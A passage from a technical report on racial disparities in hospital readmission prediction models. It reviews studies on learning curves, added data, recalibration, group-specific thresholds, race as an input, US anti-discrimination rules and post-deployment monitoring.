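4. Calculate FNR for each racial group in the test set and plot it against that group's number of training stays.
5. Repeat with new samples, up to 50 times for the smaller sizes, and average the results.

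Chen and colleagues fit each group's curve with

$$E_g(n_g) = \alpha_g\, n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$$

where *n* is the group's number of records and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and any lasting bias.

More records of the same kind will help a group if its curve is still falling at the right-hand end, but not if it is flat there. If both groups' curves are still falling, they support the small-sample explanation only if the smaller group's curve is falling faster, so that the gap narrows.

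Curves can also cross. Suppose group A's FNR is 30% plus 200/√*n* points and group B's is 25% plus 800/√*n* points. With 1,000 records each, the FNRs are 36.3% and 50.3%. With 10,000 they are 32% and 33%, and with 100,000 they are 30.6% and 27.5%. Group B's FNR is higher until each group has 14,400 records, then lower. Two curves of this form can cross as many as twice, so extrapolating far beyond the data is risky. Chen and colleagues also warn that *δ* is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

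Their examples suggest that more data would close some gaps but not others. One model predicted book ratings from reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. Its squared error was 0.358 for those books and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves for the two groups levelled off at almost the same error, so more data should remove the gap. In a model of income, the gap in false negative rate between women and men fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the curves implied that a gap of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data.

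In their hospital example, Chen and colleagues used notes from 25,879 adults in intensive care in MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. Error fell for every racial group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. But Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3% of the cohort and White patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across racial groups, and the learning curve suggested that more records would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories instead.

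### What a small group gains from everyone else's records

A small group's predictions also depend on other patients' records. If heart failure raises the risk of readmission equally in every group, the model can learn this mostly from White patients and apply it to Asian patients. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give the group's own records and the whole training set separate terms:

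$$E_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here *n* with the subscript is the number of records from the group itself, and *n* without it is the number from all groups. If *σ* is near zero, the group's own records help no more than anyone else's, so its share of the training data hardly matters. If *τ* is near zero, other groups' records don't help. A learning curve in which all groups grow together cannot separate these terms, so the analyst also has to vary the number of records from one group while keeping the other groups' records fixed.

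Chen and colleagues found early signs that training one model on both groups' records lowers error. When they trained a separate model for each group, error rose in both groups because each model had fewer records.

The closest evidence on readmission comes from *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, which covers 212,140 Stanford patients, including 111,452 White and 8,189 Black patients. For 30-day readmission, neither training a separate model for each group nor using training batches with equal numbers from each group improved on a standard model trained on all patients. This is evidence against the idea that models miss patterns specific to other groups because White patients dominate the training data. It is weaker evidence against a shortage of records, since balanced batches only reuse the roughly 5,100 Black patients in the training set more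 often. The researchers suggest that larger samples may be needed and note that balancing might help more in smaller or more imbalanced datasets.

Studies of other tasks suggest that a group's share of the training data matters only in some cases. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not this round of training included any of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Neither a group's original share nor its original accuracy consistently predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share. The team proposes that a group's share matters more when the model represents that group's cases differently from everyone else's.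 They tested images and text, so this is only a possibility to test for readmission prediction.

*Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (Jones, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used MIMIC-IV discharge summaries to predict diagnosis codes. Across groups defined by sex, age, race and insurance, a group's share of the data did not correlate significantly with any performance measure, but the difference between its typical diagnoses and everyone's did. Age probably accounts for much of this correlation, because patients under 30 had by far the most unusual diagnoses. When only groups defined by race and sex were compared, neither share of the data nor difference in diagnoses correlated significantly with performance.

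### Adding records from other sources

Tan and colleagues tested directly whether more data improves accuracy for particular racial groups. They used data from 12 hospitals in eICU, a database of intensive care stays across the United States, and from three admission types that they describe as coming from MIMIC-IV. For each hospital or admission type, they trained a model on 1,000 records and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 records from the same source or another one, retrained the model and measured the change in accuracy. In a second version, they added records from only one racial group. The models in the MIMIC experiments predicted death in hospital, not readmission.

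Adding training records had erratic effects in eICU. At one hospital, extra records from any source made the model more accurate for White and Black patients but usually less accurate for the "Other" group. At another, even extra records from the same hospital sometimes made it less accurate for Black patients. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) had already found that combining sources can reduce accuracy for the worst-served group. It suggests that the benefit of more records competes with the harm of training on a different population.

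Tan and colleagues found no significant link between the change in a group's accuracy and either its share of the new training data or the number of its records they added. Choosing the most similar source didn't reliably help either. The one exception was with LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences, where all three strategies predicted improvement for Black patients.

In the main MIMIC results table, adding emergency records to the emergency model changes accuracy by −0.010 for Black patients and +0.008 for White patients. Adding them to the urgent-care model changes accuracy by −0.042 for Black patients and +0.016 for White patients. These group labels are probably wrong, because two later tables in the same paper list the same numbers under different groups.

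| Emergency model | Urgent-care model | Label in the main table | Label in the later tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.002 | +0.005 | Asian | Not listed |
| −0.010 | −0.042 | Black | Asian |
| −0.004 | −0.018 | Hispanic | Black |
| +0.020 | +0.007 | Other | Hispanic |
| +0.008 | +0.016 | White | Other |
| +0.001 | −0.001 | Overall | White |

The main table's headings seem to have slipped by one column. With the later labels, the average change weighted by group size is about 0.002 for the emergency model and 0.005 for the urgent-care model. These averages match the first row, so that row is probably the overall result. The changes would then be −0.004 and −0.018 for Black patients, and +0.001 and −0.001 for White patients.

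Both sets of labels provide little evidence about urgent care, because the data include only 17 urgent stays by Black patients and 12 by Asian patients. One changed prediction among 17 patients shifts accuracy by 0.059, more than either figure for Black patients. The 746 urgent stays in the data are also too few for 1,000 training and 400 test records, and the paper does not explain how the team made up the difference. The emergency figures are only slightly more reliable, because a test set of 400 would include about 40 Black patients, and one changed prediction would shift their accuracy by 0.025.

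Tan and colleagues' records may not come from MIMIC-IV. Their cohort has exactly the same Asian, Black, Hispanic and Other counts as Chen and colleagues' MIMIC-III cohort from 2018, and its White count differs by one. MIMIC-III also sorts adult admissions into only these three types, and Irene Chen worked on both papers. If the team reused the older cohort, their results and their counts of admission type by race describe intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012, and the counts would be a poor guide to MIMIC-IV's wider hospital population.

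The MIMIC tests of share and count are also weak. Each correlation uses only nine combinations of sources, so it would have to be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to be statistically significant. For Black patients, the correlation between change in share and change in accuracy was −0.20, with a rough 95% interval from −0.8 to 0.5. Their share never changed by more than four percentage points. In the second version, the team added only one group's records. The table for that version repeats the accuracy changes from the first version exactly, so it is not a separate test.

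The eICU experiments are better evidence that adding records from elsewhere is unreliable. But they used 1,000 to 2,000 training records, so they provide little evidence about a readmission model trained on more than 250,000.

### Predicted and actual outcome rates

Tan and colleagues propose a different explanation based on mean discrepancy, their term for the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. In the eICU data, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. When adding records reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy tended to rise.

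The two are linked by arithmetic. Let *TP* be the number of correct flags, *FP* the number of false flags and *FN* the number of missed patients. The model flags *TP* + *FP* patients, and *TP* + *FN* have the outcome, so the difference is *FP* − *FN*. The total number of errors is *FP* + *FN*, which cannot be smaller than that difference. For a group of *n* patients,

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{|FP - FN|}{n} \le \frac{FP + FN}{n} = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

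So accuracy can be at most 1 minus the discrepancy. A group with a discrepancy of 0.10 cannot have an accuracy above 0.90.

This limit does not mean that discrepancy causes low accuracy. In the earlier example, a model flags 300 of 1,000 patients, 120 of them correctly, and misses 80 readmitted patients. The hospital could raise the threshold to flag 200 patients, perhaps 95 of them correctly, or it could flag nobody.

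| Patients flagged | Discrepancy | Highest possible accuracy | Actual accuracy | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 52.5% |
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |

Flagging nobody gives both the largest discrepancy and the highest accuracy. Every row uses the same model and training data, and only the threshold changes. Accuracy is a poor goal for follow-up care because it rises here as the model misses more patients.

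The correlation Tan and colleagues found follows partly from how the discrepancy is calculated. Models of rare outcomes often make mostly one kind of error, such as missing deaths. When *FP* is close to zero, the discrepancy nearly equals the error rate, so the two have to move together. The discrepancy is also not much use for choosing data in advance, because an analyst has to add the records, retrain the model and compare its predictions with the true outcomes to calculate the new value, and by then the accuracy is known too.

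Mean discrepancy cannot explain an AUROC gap either, because changing the threshold alters the discrepancy and leaves AUROC the same.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether recalibration could replace better data. They fitted isotonic regression on 200 held-out records. This method adjusts predicted risks to match observed rates without reversing patients' order by risk. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the best, median and worst additions of eICU data.

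| Group | Best, uncalibrated | Best, calibrated | Median, uncalibrated | Median, calibrated | Worst, uncalibrated | Worst, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The team concludes that choosing good data matters more than calibration and that combining the two generally works best. Only White patients gained from calibration in all three cases. For Black patients, calibration lowered both the best and the worst results. One likely reason is that 200 records include few patients from the smaller groups.

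The comparison is also biased in favor of data selection. Picking the best of a dozen sources after seeing the test results would produce an apparent gain even if every change were random, and picking the worst would produce a similar loss. The uncalibrated results for Black patients seem to fit this pattern, with +4.2 for the best source and −4.1 for the worst.

### When the largest group has the lowest AUROC

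In the audit by Najafi and colleagues, AUROC was lowest for White patients, who had the most records. The model used 23,430 features, many of them rare codes, so it should have been especially prone to variance in small groups. In Adisa's audit, AUROC was lower for Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients by at most 0.006, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Training size is not the main reason for the order of the racial groups in Najafi and colleagues' results, because White patients would then have the highest AUROC. Their low AUROC more likely reflects noise, probably due in part to age. Among patients with MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, Jones and colleagues report a median age of 63 for White patients, 56 or 57 for Black patients and 51 or 52 for Hispanic patients, depending on sex. If AUROC falls by roughly 0.002 per year of age, the age difference between Hispanic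 and White patients would account for about half of the 0.046 gap in their AUROCs.

These results do not prove that the smaller groups have enough records. Hispanic patients' AUROC might be even higher with more records, and their younger age could be masking the effect of having too few. Small samples are also a more plausible problem for groups such as Korean patients, whom the usual categories combine with other groups.

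A high AUROC also does not rule out a gap in FNR, because a shortage of records may distort a group's average predicted risk without affecting how patients within the group are ranked. There is a hint of this in the Stanford study's model of in-hospital death, where balanced training roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.0065 to about 0.003, but did not clearly improve their AUROC.

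A researcher could test whether MIMIC-IV has too few Hispanic patients by removing a random half of them from the training data, keeping everyone else, and retraining about 20 times with different halves. If Hispanic patients' FNR and AUROC barely change, doubling their records would probably not help much. If their FNR clearly rises, the group is still short of data, even though its AUROC is higher than White patients'. The same test on White patients would show whether their low AUROC is related to sample size.

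## Choosing a response to a confirmed gap

A hospital that has confirmed a gap and found its likely cause can change the outcome data, the inputs, the predicted risks or the threshold. Each change fixes a different problem, and the wrong one can widen the gap.

| Likely cause | Response | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The labels miss readmissions to other hospitals | Add state discharge records or insurance claims, then relabel and retrain | FNR by race on the more complete labels |
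| The inputs miss illnesses or circumstances | Add all diagnoses, test results, drugs or social information | FNR by race with the same number of flags |
| The group has too few training records | Add records from the same hospital | Whether the group's learning curve is still falling |
| Predicted risks are too high or too low for one group | Recalibrate | Observed readmission rate at each predicted risk |
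| Predicted risks are right, but one group has fewer high-risk patients | Lower the threshold for everyone and add follow-up places, or set separate thresholds | FNR, PPV and the number of places needed |

The labels should come first, because the other corrections depend on them, and recalibrating to incomplete labels can create a gap.

### Separate thresholds, worked through

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and the predicted risks match the observed rates in both.

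| Predicted risk | Patients in A | Readmitted in A | Patients in B | Readmitted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 20 | 10 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 180 | 54 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 160 | 32 |
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 640 | 64 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 160 |

With a threshold of 30% for everyone, the model misses 40% of readmitted patients in group A and 60% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 20% makes the two rates equal.

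| | Group A, threshold 30% | Group B, threshold 30% | Group B, threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 360 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 64 | 96 |
| FNR | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| FPR | 22.5% | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| PPV | 40% | 32% | 26.7% |

The FPR gap reverses direction and the PPV gap grows from 8 points to 13. The hospital also needs 660 follow-up places instead of 500. Of the 160 extra patients it flags, 32 are readmitted.

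If the hospital has only 500 places, it can still equalize FNR by flagging about 227 patients in group A and 273 in group B. The model then misses about 51% of readmitted patients in both groups. Compared with the single threshold, this approach catches about 15 more readmitted patients in group B but about 22 fewer in group A.

A third option is to lower the threshold to 20% for everyone, which takes 760 places. FNR falls to 30% in group A and stays at 40% in group B, so the gap is half its original size and neither group has fewer patients flagged. This option needs 100 more places than separate thresholds, but staff don't need to know anyone's race to use it.

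Separate thresholds also treat patients with the same predicted risk differently. A patient in group B with a predicted risk of 20% gets a call, while the 100 patients in group A with the same predicted risk do not. This is hard to justify when the predictions are accurate. If the model understates risk in group B, there is a better case for separate thresholds, but recalibration addresses the problem more directly.

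### Recalibration and a synthetic comparison

Recalibration would do nothing in the example above, because the predicted risks are already correct. It would help if the model gave a score of 20% to group B patients whose true risk was 30%. Correcting those scores would bring the patients above the common threshold.

As long as recalibration keeps each group's patients in the same order, it flags the same patients as a separate threshold for each group on the original scores. Recalibrating by race therefore also requires each patient's race at the time of scoring.

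Roy and colleagues compared the two corrections in 48 runs on their synthetic patients, grouped by insurance rather than race. They first recalibrated each group's scores, then chose separate thresholds to minimize the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences in FNR and FPR.

| | Average equalized-odds gap | Runs in which the gap shrank | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
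| No correction | 0.509 | – | 0.064 |
| Group recalibration | 0.518 | 19 of 48 | 0.058 |
| Group recalibration, then group thresholds | 0.224 | 48 of 48 | 0.058 |

Recalibration alone widened the gap in 28 runs, even though it usually improved calibration. A hospital can't assume that better-calibrated scores will have more equal error rates.

The thresholds' perfect record is less surprising because Roy and colleagues chose them to reduce this measure. They tested the thresholds on held-out patients, but those patients came from the same synthetic population. Their search allowed overall accuracy to fall by up to 4% and did not limit the number of flags, so some of the resulting thresholds might require more follow-up places than a real hospital has.

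### Correcting combined groups

Correcting a model for race and then for gender may still leave it performing worse for Black women than for Black patients or women overall. Researchers tested corrections for combined groups like this one on 160,016 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, but their models predicted hospital admission, not readmission.

One method adjusts predicted risks until they match the observed rates to within about one percentage point in each group and risk band. Applying it to race and gender separately reduced calibration error in the combined race-and-gender groups by 10.6%, while applying it to the combined groups reduced the error by 21.2%.

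Another method trains the model to balance overall accuracy against the highest FNR of any group. When applied to combined groups, it reduced their FNRs by 11% compared with no correction. The reductions are apparently relative, so an FNR of 40% would fall to about 36%. AUROC was 0.85 with and without the corrections.

Lowering the highest false negative rate (FNR) among the groups has an advantage over equalizing FNR, because missing more patients in the better-served group can close the gap but can't lower the highest rate. But the smallest group by race and sex, American Indian or Alaska Native men, had only about 180 visits, too few for a reliable result.

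### Neighborhood data

Patients may return to hospital because they have no car or live far from a clinic, and these facts rarely appear in diagnosis codes or test results. For *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (2023), Yang, Kwak and colleagues therefore linked MIMIC-IV to county data on income, education, transport and access to care. They studied 54,380 hospital stays of at least three days by adults who had been in intensive care. About 6% of the stays were followed by a non-elective readmission within 30 days.

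Adding the county data to a model that used structured records left its AUROC unchanged at 0.67. With county data alone, AUROC was 0.57.

In a model that also used clinical notes, adding a county index of social vulnerability lowered FPR from 0.35 to 0.27 and calibration error from 0.39 to 0.35, but the model identified fewer readmitted patients. Raising the threshold would also lower FPR and cause the model to miss more of these patients. An average calibration error of 0.35 when only 6% of stays lead to readmission implies that the predicted risks were far too high. Ordinary recalibration would probably have corrected more of this error than the county index did.

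The results for Black patients with diabetes were no more encouraging. Across three outcomes, three performance measures and nine combinations of inputs, county data significantly improved 7 of 81 results and significantly worsened another 7.

One reason may be that county data are too coarse. Massachusetts has only 14 counties, so patients from very different neighborhoods get the same values. Yang and colleagues chose counties to protect patients' privacy, and they expect information about individual patients to be more useful. A hospital could collect some of it by asking at discharge whether the patient has transport and help at home.

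The county data were more useful for auditing. FPR was higher for Black patients and for patients from counties with low incomes or many public transport commuters. An audit by race alone would not have shown the possible link with transport.

### Race as a model input

Neither Adisa nor Najafi and colleagues published error rates for a version of their readmission model without race. The closest comparison on MIMIC-IV uses models that predict admission from the emergency department. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on the same visits, one with race and one without, and repeated the training 50 times.

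AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it, but the error rates changed sharply for some groups.

| Group | Admission rate | FNR without race | FNR with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| Black | 28.6% | 46.5% | 56.8% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 51.1% | 61.1% |
| Asian | 31.1% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Other | 30.4% | 41.6% | 44.8% |

Adding race to the model doubled the FNR gap between Black and White patients, from 11 percentage points to 22. Among 25,073 test visits by Black patients, the model missed about 735 more admissions but raised about 774 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy for Black patients hardly changed.

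The model that used race had learned that staff admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients with similar recorded symptoms. The central dispute is whether such a difference reflects what patients need. If it does, using race makes the predictions more accurate, but if staff wrongly send some patients home, a model that uses race will repeat their mistakes.

There is some evidence of unequal decisions at another Boston hospital. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, by Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, covers 339,400 emergency visits to a children's hospital. Black children had 23% lower odds of admission than White children after the team matched visits on complaint, vital signs, insurance and many other factors. Among children triaged as "emergent", the odds were 14% lower. Unrecorded differences between the children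 could explain part of these gaps.

For readmission, including race could have the opposite effect. Black patients had a higher readmission rate than White patients in Najafi and colleagues' cohort, so including it might raise their scores and lower their FNR. It would probably lower scores for the Other/Unknown group, which had the lowest readmission rate. Those patients could lose follow-up partly because nobody recorded their race.

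Including race is most justified when other inputs mean different things in different groups. In Zink and colleagues' cancer study, adding race corrected a model that had underestimated risk among Black participants. When the outcome depends on unequal access or treatment, as readmission can, removing race is easiest to justify.

Licoppe and colleagues recommend leaving race out of disease models unless developers have first tested its effects, and they suggest that race may be better suited to audits. This is a sensible default for readmission models too. A hospital should add race only if it has reason to trust the labels and adding race lowers FNR in the worst-served group at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

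KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more specialties and hospitals are giving up tools that adjust for race. Seven New York City health systems in a program called CERCA stopped adjusting for race in one of the program's three priority algorithms. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for using a race-free estimate of kidney function in decisions about drugs.

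Some kidney specialists have resisted this change. MDedge describes their concern that removing race could overstate the severity of kidney disease, and cites a 2020 commentary that called for more caution to keep the estimates accurate. But the kidney debate can't settle whether a readmission score should include race, because kidney formulas estimate a physical quantity, while race in a readmission score mostly stands in for patients' circumstances.

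### Current US rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans racial discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include software and non-automated tools such as triage flowcharts, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A score that helps decide who gets follow-up would probably count as such a tool. The rule does not ban race as an input outright.

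Hospitals had to comply by May 2025 and must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* cautions that changes at HHS had left its enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

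Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. In July 2026, HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for policies that affect racial groups unequally without intent to discriminate. The change took effect immediately, without public comment, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent.

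An error gap alone is therefore unlikely to violate the Title VI regulations. Separate thresholds carry a greater legal risk because they openly treat patients with the same score differently by race. When HHS announced the change, it criticized race-based decisions that organizations make to reduce their enforcement risk. The announcement does not mention clinical risk scores, so it is uncertain how HHS or a court would view separate thresholds. Recalibration by race could raise the same objection. A hospital should get legal advice before using either method. Better labels, new clinical inputs and a lower threshold for everyone do not require it to treat patients differently by race.

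A hospital that removes race from its model still needs to record it for audits. In July 2025, however, Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026).

University researchers recalculated mortality ratings for 6,895 dialysis centers without using race and ethnicity as factors. Of the centers with the highest shares of Black patients, 27% moved into a better category, although their care had not changed. Hospitals can still audit readmission models using race from their own records, but they have fewer outside sources for filling in missing entries.

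### What to monitor after a change

A hospital should track flags, FNR, PPV and calibration by race, along with the share of flagged patients whom staff actually reach. It should also track deaths within 30 days and the share of patients with no recorded race.

Successful follow-up can make a model look worse. In the earlier example, the model flagged 120 of the 200 readmitted patients in group A. If follow-up prevents a fifth of those 120 readmissions, 96 recorded readmissions remain among flagged patients and 80 among the rest. The recorded FNR rises from 40% to 45%, and PPV falls from 40% to 32%. If follow-up worked only in group A, an audit would show the model getting worse for group A even though those patients had benefited.

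A model retrained on these records could then underestimate the risk of patients like those helped by follow-up. The hospital should record who received follow-up so that analysts can account for it.

Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026) studied a similar feedback loop in discharge decisions in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*. If a hospital always sends one group home early, it never learns whether a longer stay would have helped them. In simulations, models retrained under fixed risk thresholds could remain biased. Basing the number of discharges on how many patients were in the hospital gave the model more varied stays to learn from. This approach reduced differences in readmission costs between demographic groups by 38% to 63%, after adjustment for baseline risk.

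Follow-up programs could use similar variation. If staff can make more calls in some weeks than in others, patients with similar scores will get different care for reasons unrelated to their health, and the hospital can compare their outcomes.

Automatic alarms can help detect a widening gap, but they need local tuning. Roy and colleagues' monitor checked synthetic patients in groups of 1,200. It detected 40 of 48 deliberate shifts, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three random cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. MIMIC-IV records about 100 stays a day, so a delay of 3,000 stays would be about a month there, in addition to the 30 days needed to observe each outcome.

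FNR measures only whether the model flagged patients, so even a lasting reduction in the FNR gap does not show that patients fared better. Lowering group B's threshold flagged 32 more readmitted patients. If staff reached half of them and follow-up prevented one in ten of their readmissions, the change would prevent fewer than two readmissions per 1,000 discharges. A randomized trial of the newly flagged patients would need about 25,000 per arm to detect an effect that small. Most hospitals would have to join a larger trial to learn whether patients benefit, but in the meantime they could at least check whether patients in each group got their calls and appointments.
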